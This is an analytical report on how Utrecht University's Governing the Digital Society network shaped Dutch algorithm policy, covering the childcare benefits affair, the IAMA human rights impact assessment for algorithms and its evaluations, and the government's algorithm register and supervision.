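# The influence of Utrecht University's Governing the Digital Society on Dutch and EU algorithm policy

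## The Utrecht network and the childcare benefits affair, to 2021

Governing the Digital Society is a research network at Utrecht University. Its members study how governments, companies and citizens use data, algorithms and online platforms, and who should set the rules for them. The university started it in September 2019 as a "focus area", its term for a funded programme that brings together researchers from different faculties. The network's clearest influence on policy is the IAMA (Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes, in English FRAIA), a set of questions that helps an organisation work out how an algorithm may affect human rights. The Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations (the Interior Ministry) commissioned it during the childcare benefits affair, in which the Dutch tax authority treated innocent parents as fraudsters.

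### The network and its people

The network's funding was modest. Utrecht University gave four new focus areas a total of 1.6 million euros for the four years to August 2023, according to Data School's *Governing the Digital Society is a new focus area at Utrecht University*. Split equally, that would be 100,000 euros a year for each.

Four scholars led the launch of the network: José van Dijck (media studies), Albert Meijer (public administration), Anna Gerbrandy (competition law) and Mirko Tobias Schäfer of the Data School, a Utrecht research and teaching group that does projects for outside organisations. Van Dijck and Meijer headed the network. Anne Helmond, a media scholar who works on platforms and apps, later became co-director.

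The title of Utrecht University's *How to develop and apply principles of (good) governance in digital societies?* is the network's basic question. The network's members expect such principles to conflict, for instance when more security means less privacy or when a more accurate system is harder to control democratically. They look for rules of fair governance at every level, from individual institutions to the European Union.

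In practice the network is a loose collection of projects. Utrecht University's *Affiliations* lists Modern Bigness, on whether European competition law can deal with the power of large digital companies, and ALGOPOL, on whether careful use of algorithms by the police strengthens citizens' trust in them. The university later announced a far larger project in *Millions in funding allocated to research into ‘the algorithmic society’*. ALGOSOC, a consortium of five Dutch universities, had won 21.3 million euros from the government, of which Utrecht expected about 3.5 million. Van Dijck and Meijer lead the Utrecht team, which includes Schäfer and Janneke Gerards, a professor of fundamental rights law.

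This loose structure makes credit hard to assign. Policy work from Utrecht is usually credited to a professor or to the Data School. Utrecht University acknowledges that the Data School's core team overlaps with the network's. Work that the network's members did after September 2019 can fairly be called the network's, as long as the people who did it are credited first. Credit for earlier work belongs to the researchers and the university.

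Some of the most relevant work predates the network, including the Data Ethics Decision Aid (DEDA), an impact assessment for data projects made by the Data School and the university's Ethics Institute. The Data School reported that a number of municipalities and other Dutch government organisations had adopted DEDA by the time the network launched.

Max Vetzo, Gerards and Remco Nehmelman laid the legal groundwork in their 2018 study *Algoritmes en grondrechten* (Algorithms and fundamental rights). The Dutch government gave parliament a formal response to the study on 28 March 2019. In a letter of 8 October on AI, public values and human rights, the Dutch government (2019) described its policy as building on that response.

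Another Utrecht study, on the legal aspects of algorithms that make decisions, reached ministers in 2020. They discussed it in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2020), a set of written answers to the lower house of parliament. The study covered cases ranging from self-driving cars to the collection of traffic fines. It is not surprising that the Interior Ministry chose Utrecht when it wanted a human rights test for algorithms, because Utrecht had a lawyer whose work already underlay cabinet policy and a group whose practical tool was in use at town halls.

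### The benefits affair

Dutch parents who pay for childcare can claim an allowance, which the tax authority pays in advance and settles afterwards. For years the authority pursued suspected fraud harshly. Officials stopped payments and demanded back the full allowance, often tens of thousands of euros, over small errors such as a missing document or an unpaid part of the parents' own contribution. The demands drove many families into debt.

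The tax authority used an algorithmic risk-classification model to score applications for the likelihood of error or fraud, and staff examined those with the highest scores. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, so a parent without it could be checked when an otherwise identical Dutch parent would not be. In July 2020 the Data Protection Authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) concluded that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

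The model did not cause the affair on its own. In July 2022, replying to a report by Amnesty International, the Dutch government (2022) pointed out that many factors had led to the affair, while Amnesty had concentrated on the algorithms. The government had an interest in saying this, but it was right. An unbiased risk model would have changed which parents came under suspicion, but the authority would still have ruined those it caught in a small mistake.

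On 17 December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"). It concluded that officials, lawmakers and administrative judges had failed the parents and that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned over the affair on 15 January 2021.

In its response to the committee, the cabinet announced measures on harsh decisions by agencies, the government's use of data, citizens' access to justice and discrimination by public bodies. Members of parliament wanted more on algorithms. After motions by two opposition leaders, Lilian Marijnissen and Jesse Klaver, the government began to search its risk models for improper use of nationality, ethnicity and place of birth. State Secretary Raymond Knops described the search in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2021) and said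 agencies would have to remove any data contaminated by such use.

A week later, on 10 June, the Dutch government (2021) sent parliament a policy agenda. The cabinet planned to create a legal basis for processing sensitive personal data to detect discrimination in a model, have legal and ethical experts review its guidelines on data analysis, and look into a public register of algorithms.

### Why the ministry wanted a human rights test

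The letters to parliament suggest that the Interior Ministry's order for the IAMA had an earlier and less dramatic origin than these events.

The interior minister's policy letter of October 2019 announced several new measures, but not a human rights assessment. The minister thought it too early to judge whether control mechanisms such as standards and audits worked, let alone to make them compulsory. Amnesty International's *Reactie Amnesty Brief regering AI, publieke waarden en mensenrechten* (2019), dated 28 November, welcomed the government's intention to prevent human rights violations, with reservations. When parliament debated the letter on 4 December, the GroenLinks member Nevin Özütok raised Amnesty's recommendation of a binding human rights test for the design and use of AI systems.

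On 13 March, the Dutch government (2020) told parliament in reply that the Interior Ministry was exploring a human rights impact assessment for public bodies. The assessment would let them identify and address possible effects on human rights early. Companies might also use it later. Özütok's question may have given officials the idea, or it may only have led ministers to mention work already under way.

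Amnesty was not the only possible source, either. On 20 December 2019 the Dutch government (2019) had sent parliament an independent study of the supervision of government algorithms, in which consultants recommended an impact assessment before public bodies used algorithms. In the March letter ministers also discussed a United Nations report on digital welfare states and a recent court ruling on SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud. They cited Utrecht's 2018 study as an earlier diagnosis of the problems Amnesty described, and they did not mention the benefits affair.

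The plan then moved at an ordinary bureaucratic pace. On 20 April the Dutch government (2020) again listed a "broader" human rights assessment among the Interior Ministry's projects. On 20 November, four weeks before *Ongekend onrecht*, the Dutch government (2020) promised a model for the first quarter of 2021, again without mentioning the affair. Ministers did not say in the March or November letter who would write it. In the letter of 10 June 2021, they named Utrecht as the university developing the IAMA on the cabinet's behalf. They still listed it as a follow-up to the policy letter of October 2019, although they answered motions about the benefits affair elsewhere in the June letter.

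The plan therefore came nine months before the committee's report and ten months before the cabinet fell. But the affair had already led the state secretary for finance, Menno Snel, to resign in December 2019, and the officials who drafted the March letter almost certainly knew about it. Still, the documented motives are the wider debate about AI and human rights and, more specifically, a question from an opposition member.

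The affair did change how the IAMA was received. Utrecht University's *IAMA makes careful decision about deployment of algorithms possible*, written in late 2021, opens with the scandal and presents the IAMA as a way to help prevent another. This is a reasonable description of the tool's purpose, but it is wrong about what led to its development.

### Publication and authorship

References to the IAMA date its publication to February, July or December 2021. February cannot be right, because on 3 June Knops told parliament that the ministry would publish it "soon". A week later, ministers expected to have it by the end of the month.

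July fits that timetable, but Heleen Janssen, a legal researcher at Amsterdam and Cambridge, described the ministry's human rights assessment as still in preparation in *Noodzakelijke informatie om risico's, baten en effectiviteit van AI-systemen te beoordelen*, a note filed with the Senate under 12 October 2021. She may have been working from an older draft, since her note sets out a procedure in four steps and the Utrecht team built the *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten & Algoritmen (IAMA)* (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, 2021) around three phases. Schäfer, a co-author of the IAMA, dates it to December on a personal website.

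Most likely, the team finished the text in the summer and it was public by December, but it cannot be dated more precisely than the second half of 2021. Utrecht staff were already running sessions with it that year, according to the Dutch government (2024).

Gerards wrote the IAMA with three members of the Data School, Schäfer, Iris Muis and Arthur Vankan. The consultancy Dialogic also lists the IAMA among its own work, developed "in collaboration with Utrecht University". Dialogic does not appear in the university's account or the letter of June 2021, so it probably had a supporting role.

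### Research for paying partners

The Data School calls this way of working "entrepreneurial research". Its researchers build tools with and for paying partners, including companies, non-profit organisations and governments, and use the contact to study how those organisations handle data. The tools can also bring in further work. In *Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA)*, the Data School offers organisations courses and guidance on the instrument it wrote for the ministry.

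One objection is that the Utrecht group has reason to avoid conclusions that public bodies would dislike, because it is funded partly by their commissions, and to think questionnaires useful, because it teaches one. The IAMA lends this objection some support. Amnesty had asked for a binding test, but the cabinet wanted a voluntary aid, and Utrecht made one. This could have happened without any pressure on the researchers, because a client shapes much of the result by choosing what to commission.

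In reply, Data School (2024) states that it safeguards its independence and autonomy when it works with partners. The statement would be more convincing if it explained how, for example through a right to publish findings that a client dislikes. The group also presents its partnerships as a way to test policy options and new tools under working conditions, which researchers outside government cannot easily do. DEDA's early spread among municipalities suggests that the group does have access to government.

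Utrecht University's article on the IAMA is also small evidence in the group's favour. It reported Amnesty's verdict that the government's measures after the affair were "inadequate", and Amnesty's renewed call for a binding test. A university wholly under its client's influence would probably have left that out of an article about the client's instrument. None of this evidence shows whether the Data School would have written a tougher tool for a different client.

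### What would count as influence

A university can be busy around government for years without changing what government does. Several kinds of evidence bear on whether Utrecht did more than that. They run roughly from weak to strong:

- **A commission.** The Interior Ministry paid for the IAMA, so it valued Utrecht's expertise. But ministries commission many reports that nobody opens again.
- **Use by public bodies.** An agency that works through an assessment spends staff time on it, which is a better sign. Its officials may still complete the form and carry on exactly as planned.
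- **Citation in parliament.** When ministers or members of parliament rely on a work to argue for a policy, it has entered the making of rules for everyone. The 2018 study had got this far by October 2019. Politicians do also cite research to dress up decisions they have already taken.
- **A legal duty.** A law that obliges agencies to carry out an assessment outlasts the enthusiasm of individual officials. To credit Utrecht with one, it is not enough that the duty resembles the IAMA. Amnesty and the government's own consultants had recommended similar tests before Utrecht wrote its version, so the link has to show in the drafting history or in the wording.
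- **Changed decisions about citizens.** An agency drops or redesigns an algorithm because of what an assessment brought to light, and people receive different treatment as a result. This is the outcome that would have mattered to the parents in the benefits affair. It is also the hardest to document, since, as Amnesty complained in 2021, Dutch agencies could keep the use and workings of their algorithms secret.

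## How the human rights assessment works and how agencies have used it

The IAMA is a long questionnaire that a team fills in, ideally before its organisation starts using an algorithm. The project leader, a lawyer and someone who knows the field take part throughout. Data scientists, managers and others join for the questions that concern them, and the organisation can invite citizens or interest groups. The team discusses each question and records its answer with the main reasons, so that the organisation can later account for its decision.

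### The four parts

The 2021 version of the assessment has 57 questions in four parts. The English edition, the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations' *Impact Assessment Fundamental rights and algorithms* (2022), is 99 pages long, including explanations.

In part 1 (8 questions), the team explains why it wants the algorithm, describing the problem, the aim, the public values at stake, the legal basis and the division of responsibilities. The aim has to be specific enough to measure results against. "Protection of national security" is too vague on its own, but analysing texts automatically to save four full-time jobs is specific enough. Part 1 also prohibits an organisation from using an algorithm that is likely to affect fundamental rights if the organisation lacks an adequate legal basis. The organisation also may not use one if it cannot keep clear who is responsible for what.

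Part 2 (23 questions) covers the data and the algorithm itself. The team examines where the data come from, what biases they contain, how often the algorithm is wrong and whether anyone can explain its results. The guidance includes the example of a program that appeared to tell huskies from wolves but had learned to tell grass from snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow.

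Part 3 has 19 questions about the algorithm's use. The team describes which decisions will follow from the algorithm's output, what role staff will play, how the algorithm will affect citizens and how auditors can examine it.

Part 4 (7 questions) is the human rights assessment proper. The team works through these steps:

1. Which fundamental right does the algorithm affect?
2. Does a specific law, such as data protection or equal treatment law, already regulate the matter?
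3. How serious is the interference with the right?
4. What aim does the algorithm serve?
5. Will the algorithm achieve that aim?
6. Would a milder means achieve it too?
7. Does the benefit justify the harm?

*Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, 2026), the second version of the tool, explains how to judge the seriousness of an algorithm's interference with a human right. The team considers how close the affected part of the right lies to basic values such as autonomy and dignity, and how much of the right would remain. It then rates the interference as serious, medium or light, and this rating determines how demanding the later steps are. A serious interference is acceptable only if the algorithm will probably work very well and no alternative exists, while a small improvement can be enough to justify a light one. European courts reason in much the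 same way when they decide whether a government may restrict a right.

If the algorithm fails, the team can change the design, add safeguards or choose another method, and then go through the questions again.

### An invented example

The municipality in this example and all its figures are invented. It pays welfare to 6,000 people. Each year staff pick 600 files at random and find a wrong payment in 48 of them, or 8%, which suggests about 480 wrong payments in all. The municipality wants an algorithm to rank the files, so that staff can check the 600 it ranks as most suspicious.

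The project leader first states the aim as "fighting fraud". Nobody could measure that, so the team settles on correcting at least 100 wrong payments a year with the same 600 checks. The lawyer cites the municipality's general power to check claims. If the lawyer decides this power is too vague to cover ranking people by risk, the project ends here.

In part 2 the team discovers that the developer planned to train the algorithm on files in which staff had suspected fraud. The team switches to the results of the random checks, because the original files show whom staff distrusted rather than who received a wrong payment. In a test, 120 of the 600 highest-ranked files contain a wrong payment. The other 480 belong to people whose payments were correct, and the algorithm misses 360 wrong payments. It classifies 86% of all files correctly, compared with 92% for an algorithm that flagged nobody.

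In part 3, the team worries that staff will treat a high rank as proof of guilt. It decides that staff will not see the scores and that payments will continue during a check.

The team has more difficulty with Part 4. Of the 6,000 recipients, 1,500 were born abroad, and they receive half of the 600 checks. Their chance of a check is 20%, against 7% for everyone else, although the random checks found errors equally often in both groups. The team cannot justify this difference under equal treatment law. It traces the difference to one indicator, the number of missing documents, which tends to be higher for people who have moved between countries. Without that indicator, the algorithm finds 108 wrong payments, and the chance of a check becomes 12% for recipients born abroad and 9% for everyone else. The team rates the remaining interference as medium.

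The algorithm still meets the target of 100. Then someone proposes a letter reminding all recipients to report changes in their income. The team expects the letter to prompt 60 people to correct a mistake. Random checks would find 42 of the remaining 420 wrong payments, bringing the total corrected to 102. The municipality can meet its target without ranking anyone, so it tries the letter first.

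| Invented plan | Wrong payments corrected | People checked with nothing wrong | Chance of a check if born abroad | Chance of a check for others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random checks, as now | 48 | 552 | 10% | 10% |
| Algorithm, first design | 120 | 480 | 20% | 7% |
| Algorithm without the indicator | 108 | 492 | 12% | 9% |
| Letter and random checks | 102 | 558 | 10% | 10% |

This result depends heavily on the target. With a target of 150, the letter and random checks would have fallen short, while the letter and the algorithm would have corrected about 155. The team could also have given more weight to the algorithm sending inspectors to fewer people who have done nothing wrong. Under the IAMA, a team must state its reasons, but a team that badly wants to use its algorithm can usually find reasons to justify it.

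### The 2024 pilots

Utrecht tried the IAMA with four public bodies in early 2021, before it was published. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, June 2024) reports on the first larger test, fifteen cases that the Interior Ministry paid for. Utrecht guided eight of them, and the Rijks ICT Gilde, the ministry's pool of government technology specialists, guided the other seven. The algorithms ranged from simple decision rules to machine learning, in fields such as welfare, public order and environmental protection.

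The organisers first invited only municipalities to join the pilots. They received too few applications, so they opened the pilots to other organisations, but still struggled to fill the places. Seven municipalities supplied eight of the cases. One participant was a foundation, not a public body, and had not finished when the report came out.

According to Straatman and colleagues, participants who had doubted the value of the sessions were "always positively surprised afterwards". They liked hearing how colleagues from other professions saw the same algorithm. Their main complaint was length. They also found some questions unclear or irrelevant, had trouble getting everyone into one room, and often did not know when an answer was good enough. Many wanted a short preliminary test to show whether an algorithm needed the full assessment.

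The standard format allowed five hours for the questions, but only one for part 4, the legal core of the assessment. The Gilde told participants in advance that they would not complete a full, in-depth assessment during the pilot, and its staff noted that there was often only time to discuss data quality or performance in the abstract. Almost all the organisations brought an algorithm that they had already built or put into use, so the question of whether to have one at all came rather late.

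Utrecht helped evaluate a tool that it had written and gave courses on. Its staff led sessions, collected the feedback and co-wrote the report. The Gilde was not very independent either, since it belonged to the ministry that had commissioned the tool and its staff had attended Utrecht's training. Utrecht usually did not see the completed documents, so the report mostly shows what participants thought.

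The most important weakness, which Straatman and colleagues acknowledge, is that every organisation volunteered and picked its own case. This made favourable feedback more likely and very controversial algorithms less likely to be included. A later article, Muis, Kamphorst and Straatman (2025), in *Responsible AI Innovation in the Public Sector*, also draws on fifteen guided assessments, apparently the same ones, so it should not count as a second test.

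### The 2026 evaluation

The ministry later commissioned an evaluation from the consultancy Hooghiemstra & Partners. Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt (2026) examined completed assessments and interviewed the organisations behind them. The ministry invited dozens of organisations, and five took part. They supplied ten assessments of 57 questions each, or 570 answers in total.

The researchers marked an answer "complete" if it covered every element of the question with clear reasons, and "sufficient" if it covered the main elements but gave little support. An answer was "incomplete" if it was missing, irrelevant or too vague. Four of the ten assessments were high quality. The other six contained many incomplete or irrelevant answers, often just a few keywords.

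| Part of the IAMA | Complete | Sufficient | Incomplete | Other, such as unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Why | 54% | 14% | 27% | 5% |
| 2. Data and algorithm | 37% | 18% | 39% | 7% |
| 3. Use | 57% | 19% | 18% | 6% |
| 4. Human rights | 46% | 11% | 35% | 7% |

The organisations found part 4 the hardest, and the gap between good and bad assessments was widest there. In the good ones, teams tied each right to a specific legal provision, took the point of view of the people affected and compared alternatives, including ones without technology. In the weak ones, teams sometimes defended the algorithm only as an improvement on the old way of working. They most often left the necessity step incomplete, mainly because they had not looked into alternatives or safeguards.

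The results for part 1 look better, but four of the ten assessments had an incomplete answer on the legal basis, and six did not explain who would be responsible once the algorithm was finished. These gaps are worrying because the two prohibitions in the 2021 version concern these questions, so an organisation that does not answer them fully has not shown that it may go ahead. The tool contributed to the problem, since Blijden and colleagues found that it did not make clear when an algorithm needs a legal basis or what kind would be enough.

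The main cause of the weak answers was probably a lack of knowledge. Most of the organisations had no human rights lawyer, and only one could afford outside specialist advice. Some had hired facilitators, but they mostly kept the sessions on track. The same organisations also supplied six privacy assessments, all reasonable to excellent, so civil servants can evidently fill in a long form well once they know what a good answer looks like. Public bodies have done privacy assessments for years, the law requires them in some cases, and regulators publish guidance on them.

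The researchers stress that ten assessments from five organisations cannot represent the whole government. Participation was voluntary, so the sample probably makes the IAMA look better than it is, and assessments elsewhere may well be worse. The researchers checked only whether each answer fitted its question and whether the document was consistent. They did not compare the answers with the actual algorithms, so a well-argued answer could still be false.

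The study's most favourable finding is that all the organisations had the ethical discussion that the IAMA is meant to start. The organisations said they had held such discussions much less or not at all before the IAMA. Two were recruiting a data ethicist at the time of the study. These are the organisations' own accounts, but they agree with what participants said in the pilots.

### What version 2 changed

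Version 2, which Utrecht again produced for the ministry, came out in mid-February 2026, days before the evaluation. Blijden and colleagues had already finished their draft, so their results apply only to version 1.

The new questionnaire is shorter, at 52 pages, because most of the explanation has moved to a separate guidance document. But its four main parts now contain 68 questions, up from 57, and a closing part follows. Teams can skip the questions that don't apply to their type of algorithm (self-learning or based on fixed rules), and much of part 4 if existing law already settles whether the interference with human rights is justified. Even a team that can skip both sets has about 55 questions left. The recommended sessions add up to five or six hours, so the new version only partly addresses the complaint about length.

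More substantially, the lawyer now does research between sessions, and the team no longer has to settle part 4 in one sitting. In the guidance document, *Toelichtingsdocument Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes*, Gerards, Muis and colleagues (2026) also want at least two people present who understand the technology, so that the team does not depend on one expert. They advise organisations to do the assessment while the algorithm can still be changed.

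Some organisations in the evaluation did not know who the completed document was for or how to use it in decisions. In version 2, the team ends by weighing all the interests and writing advice on whether to use the algorithm. A responsible official or politician then decides and must explicitly accept or reject any remaining risks. The team must also name the affected groups, describe the risks to them and explain whether they have a say or can opt out. This should help counter the tendency to answer from the organisation's point of view, which Blijden and colleagues often saw.

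The stopping points have also changed. At two places in part 4, a team must stop and go "back to the drawing board" if it cannot call the algorithm reasonable. The questionnaire also rules out systems that the EU's AI Act bans. The two old prohibitions, on a missing legal basis and on unclear responsibilities, are no longer explicit rules, though the team must still answer questions on both. That seems a step backwards, because organisations had answered those questions poorly.

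Digital Government's *IAMA updated to reflect practice and regulations* (2026) gives the AI Act as another reason for the update, and the new version marks the questions that correspond to the Article 27 assessment. Version 2 also states more clearly that it is for high-risk AI systems and for algorithms that have direct legal effects or influence how the government categorises people. It still lacks the short preliminary test that participants in both studies wanted.

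### The box-ticking objection

Straatman and colleagues themselves warned that organisations could treat the IAMA as a box to tick and answer its questions without much thought. Version 2 of the IAMA states that it is not a tick list, but this statement will not prevent organisations from using it as one.

In an interview that the Dutch government published with the pilot report, Julia Straatman of Utrecht University named three benefits of the IAMA: it helps a team make an informed decision together, document how it reached that decision, and become more aware of ethical risks. The two studies support the third benefit fairly well. Sceptical participants changed their minds, and organisations began to discuss matters they had rarely discussed before, which suggests that participants did more than fill in a form.

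The documentation is much weaker. When asked how open they could be about their algorithm, several teams answered "very open", which is box-ticking. Blijden and colleagues argue that a poor document can hide a good discussion, and that one specialist can write an excellent document in an organisation that has hardly discussed the matter. Both are plausible, but citizens, judges and inspectors were not at the discussion and have to rely on the document.

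There is little evidence on the most important question, whether the assessments led to different decisions. In some pilots, participants found ethical problems serious enough to take the case back to the people responsible, but Straatman and colleagues do not report what happened next or describe any algorithm that an organisation dropped. Blijden and colleagues' interview list included a question about whether an assessment had ever led an organisation to conclude that it could not use an algorithm, but their report does not give the answers.

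The objection is too harsh on the discussions but largely right about the paperwork in six of the ten assessments. Outside checks would help with the paperwork. The IAMA is only one of several necessary measures, according to slides for a July 2024 webinar, published by the Council of Europe (2024). The others are sensible legislation and inspectors, laboratories and trusted third parties who can verify what organisations do.

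The problem would probably grow if the assessment became compulsory. Before version 2 appeared, the Dutch government was already exploring how to make a human rights assessment more binding for certain types of algorithm. Nearly everything known about the IAMA in practice comes from organisations that wanted to take part. A requirement would also cover organisations with no interest in the discussion, and they would have little reason to write more than "very open" unless someone read their answers.

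## Parliament, the algorithm register and supervision, 2022 to 2026

Within months of the IAMA's publication, members of parliament tried to make it compulsory. In a motion of 29 March 2022, Bouchallikh and Dekker-Abdulaziz (2022), of GroenLinks and D66, noted that the Interior Ministry had commissioned a human rights assessment for algorithms. They asked the government to require this assessment before anyone used an algorithm to evaluate people or make decisions about them, and to require publication of the results where possible. The lower house adopted the motion in early April.

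The only instrument the two members asked for was Utrecht's, though they did not name the university. Özütok, also of GroenLinks, had raised the idea of a duty in 2019, before the instrument existed, and Utrecht then gave parliament a specific instrument to make compulsory.

Bouchallikh and Dekker-Abdulaziz did not limit their motion to public bodies or to AI, so read literally it covered a bank's credit scores as well as a municipality's simple rule for picking welfare files.

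A Dutch parliamentary motion asks ministers to act but does not change the law. The headline of PONT Data&Privacy's *Lower House approves mandatory use of Human Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment* (2022), a reprint of a Utrecht University news item, therefore overstates the motion's effect. In the text, the university claims more cautiously that the motion "paves the way" for compulsory use.

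### A recommendation instead of a duty

The government agreed to something much narrower than the motion. The Interior Ministry (2025) told the Senate in a letter of 18 December 2025 that central government had agreed in 2022 to examine the human rights impact of new high-risk AI systems. The agreement left out municipalities, systems already in use and algorithms that were not high-risk AI. Agencies could use the IAMA "or a comparable instrument". The ministry presented the agreement as preparation for the EU's AI Act, so it is not clear that the motion had much influence on it.

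The government also promised the Senate, in a debate on 21 March 2023, that public bodies would carry out human rights assessments of their AI, repeat them and publish them. In December 2025, State Secretary Van Marum answered that public bodies are themselves responsible for assessing how their algorithms affect fundamental rights. The ministry recommends the IAMA through the Algorithm Framework, its collection of rules and advice, and encourages agencies to publish the results in the algorithm register. Van Marum promised to tell the Senate before the end of 2026 whether the assessment would become more binding for certain types of algorithm, which first had to be discussed with ministries, agencies and local governments.

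Ministers wrote to parliament about the IAMA twice in the summer of 2026 but did not announce a duty to use it. The Interior Ministry's *Bijlage bij Kamerbrief beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie*, an annex to a letter of 12 June, sets out a plan to distribute the new version and remind public bodies why they should carry out, repeat and publish assessments. The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Climate's *Brief moties, toezeggingen en rapporten digitalisering* (2026), a joint letter of 10 July, forwarded the critical evaluation by Blijden and colleagues to the lower house. Its signatories called the findings very valuable in view of the coming Article 27 assessment.

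Waiting for the EU's template for the Article 27 assessment is reasonable for algorithms that the AI Act covers, but a weak excuse for those outside it. In June the EU's AI Office was still working on the template, and the ministry wants to combine the assessment with the IAMA and the privacy assessment in one online form, so that agencies do not have to answer the same questions twice. A Dutch law based on the 2021 questionnaire might already have needed rewriting. But the Act does not cover every algorithm that profiles people, and the 2022 motion did not depend on whether an algorithm counted as high-risk AI.

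Parliament has had similar experiences with other universities. The MPs Six Dijkstra and Omtzigt asked how the government would make a scientific standard for its models enforceable. The ministry turned to Leiden University, whose researchers concluded that a practical aid for reflection and dialogue would suit the government better than a uniform standard or a checklist. In the July letter, ministers declared the motion fulfilled. Utrecht is therefore not alone in preferring structured conversation to enforceable rules, and this preference is probably due in good part to what agencies are willing to accept.

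### The Algorithm Framework

The Interior Ministry relies on the Algorithm Framework, which combines legal requirements and recommended measures from many sources, to bring the IAMA to agencies' attention. In a letter of 21 August 2025, the ministry reported that the Data Protection Authority supported this broad approach and wanted the framework to include the European standards for high-risk AI once they were ready (Interior Ministry, 2025).

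Officials who work with algorithms have been less impressed with the framework. The central government audit service (Auditdienst Rijk) studied its use at eight national bodies, including the tax authority, the benefits agency UWV and the Child Protection Board. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) reported in October that six of the eight had hardly known the framework before the auditors arrived. Staff who build and manage algorithms found it too complex and hard to get into. They also found it strongly geared to AI and less useful for other algorithms, such as automated risk selection.

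The auditors also asked the eight bodies for evidence about the algorithms themselves. Only three could largely substantiate that their algorithm complied with privacy law, though the others may still have complied. Only two of the algorithms had measurable indicators that matched their purpose. Parts 1 and 2 of the IAMA include questions on both points, and agencies that had worked through those questions properly should have had answers ready.

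The ministry has published a lot of good advice, but agencies have trouble finding the part meant for them. The audit service recommended a decision tree showing agencies which requirements apply to their type of algorithm at each stage. Participants in the IAMA pilots had asked for a similar preliminary test.

### The algorithm register

The algorithm register is a public website on which government bodies describe their algorithms. Its first version appeared in December 2022, according to the register itself. In a letter of 9 September 2025, the Interior Ministry (2025) put the launch in early 2022, but the register's date is probably right. The ministry traced the register partly to a motion by Jesse Klaver from the parliamentary year of the benefits affair.

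Neither account credits Utrecht with the design. The register's makers describe an open process with experts, users and other interested parties, so individual Utrecht researchers may have contributed. The visible connection is smaller: each entry has a field for impact assessments, where an agency can list a completed IAMA.

An entry also contains administrative details, an explanation of the algorithm and a field for the considerations behind its use. The makers hope that having to fill in these fields will make agencies explain their decisions in understandable language, so that citizens, journalists and organisations can check them.

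The ministry's guidance distinguishes high-risk AI systems (category A) from other "impactful" algorithms (category B). National bodies agreed to register their category A systems by the end of 2025. They have until the end of 2026 to register their tools for automated risk selection, most of which fall into category B.

The register grew from 675 entries on 1 January 2025 to 1,000 by early September, or about 40 new entries a month. Parliament still thought progress was too slow and passed several motions about it. The Data Protection Authority agreed, according to the August letter. It welcomed the register as a good step but found that too many of the riskier applications were still not visible. The number of entries is a poor measure of how well the register covers these applications, because an agency can register many harmless algorithms and omit a risky one.

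Agencies are not legally required to register their algorithms. The government announced a legal duty in December 2022, and the register's website still says "that obligation is coming". In August 2025 Van Marum was considering whether to make registration compulsory. Less than three weeks later, in the September letter, he called a legal duty "not (yet)" opportune, because other measures were already making agencies more mature in how they handled algorithms. The main measure was the Algorithm Framework, which the ministry would develop into a set of norms that independent IT auditors could check.

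The audit service's findings a year later make that argument look weak. Six of eight agencies barely knew the framework, so it cannot have done much of what a law would do. In fairness, Van Marum had commissioned the audits, and the version of the framework that auditors can apply was still only planned.

The service also examined 37 register entries from ten national bodies. According to Gemeente.nu, the bodies almost always filled in the administrative fields properly, but the more informative fields usually departed from the publication standard. The bodies listed almost only advantages under "considerations". Outsiders could not follow a third of the entries. The field for impact assessments was empty in two thirds of the entries, or about 25.

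An empty field may mean that the agency did no assessment or that it did one and did not publish it. A citizen reading the entry cannot tell which. The sample is small and includes no municipalities, so these proportions may not hold for the whole register. Still, the government has told the Senate that it encourages publication of assessments through the register, and most of the sampled entries offered no assessment to read.

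Purchased software is another gap. Five of the ten bodies had no process for registering algorithms bought from a supplier, and two of them called this a blind spot. Agencies were also unsure whether the developer or the user of an algorithm should register it. The Netherlands Court of Audit had warned about outsourced algorithms years earlier. Its *Algoritmes getoetst* repeated a 2021 recommendation that agencies make firm agreements with suppliers and continuously monitor whether the suppliers keep to them.

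Even a complete register would have limits. In the July 2026 letter, ministers accepted that agencies may leave out information that fraudsters could exploit, such as selection criteria. This is reasonable, since people who know the criteria can avoid triggering them. But in the benefits affair, the unlawful element was a selection criterion, the applicant's nationality. A register that omitted the criteria would not have helped the parents, and someone with access to the full model would still have had to check it.

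### Supervision and the 2026 letter on risk selection

Several bodies share that task. The Data Protection Authority enforces privacy law, and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) monitors equal treatment. Since 2023, a directorate within the Data Protection Authority has also coordinated the supervision of algorithms and AI that endanger fundamental rights.

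Van Marum's plan for auditable norms would add a layer of oversight below the national supervisors. An independent auditor would judge whether an agency met the norms, and the agency's leaders would answer for the result to their elected council or other governing body. The national supervisors would build on that oversight.

The Data Protection Authority directly influenced the rules for automated risk selection, in which an algorithm picks the files that staff will examine. European privacy law forbids decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that rest solely on automated processing. In October 2024 the authority advised that risk selection does not fall under this ban, and needs no specific law, if the agency using it meets five conditions. The cabinet applied the advice to the whole government and added it to the Algorithm Framework.

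An association of public service agencies then used Interior Ministry funding to commission a study of how its members were doing. Pro Facto carried out the study with Hooghiemstra & Partners, the consultancy that also evaluated the IAMA. The government responded in the Interior Ministry's letter of 12 June 2026, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie*.

| Condition set by the Data Protection Authority | What the study found |
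|---|---|
| Look for discrimination beforehand and deal with it | First steps, but no structural safeguards yet |
| Test for discrimination periodically | The same |
| Legal effects follow only after meaningful human involvement | A member of staff always handles the file before any decision |
| The selection has no other serious effects on the person | Agencies say they do not keep or share the selections |
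| The person can learn of the selection if a decision follows | Decisions do not mention it; some agencies are working on this |

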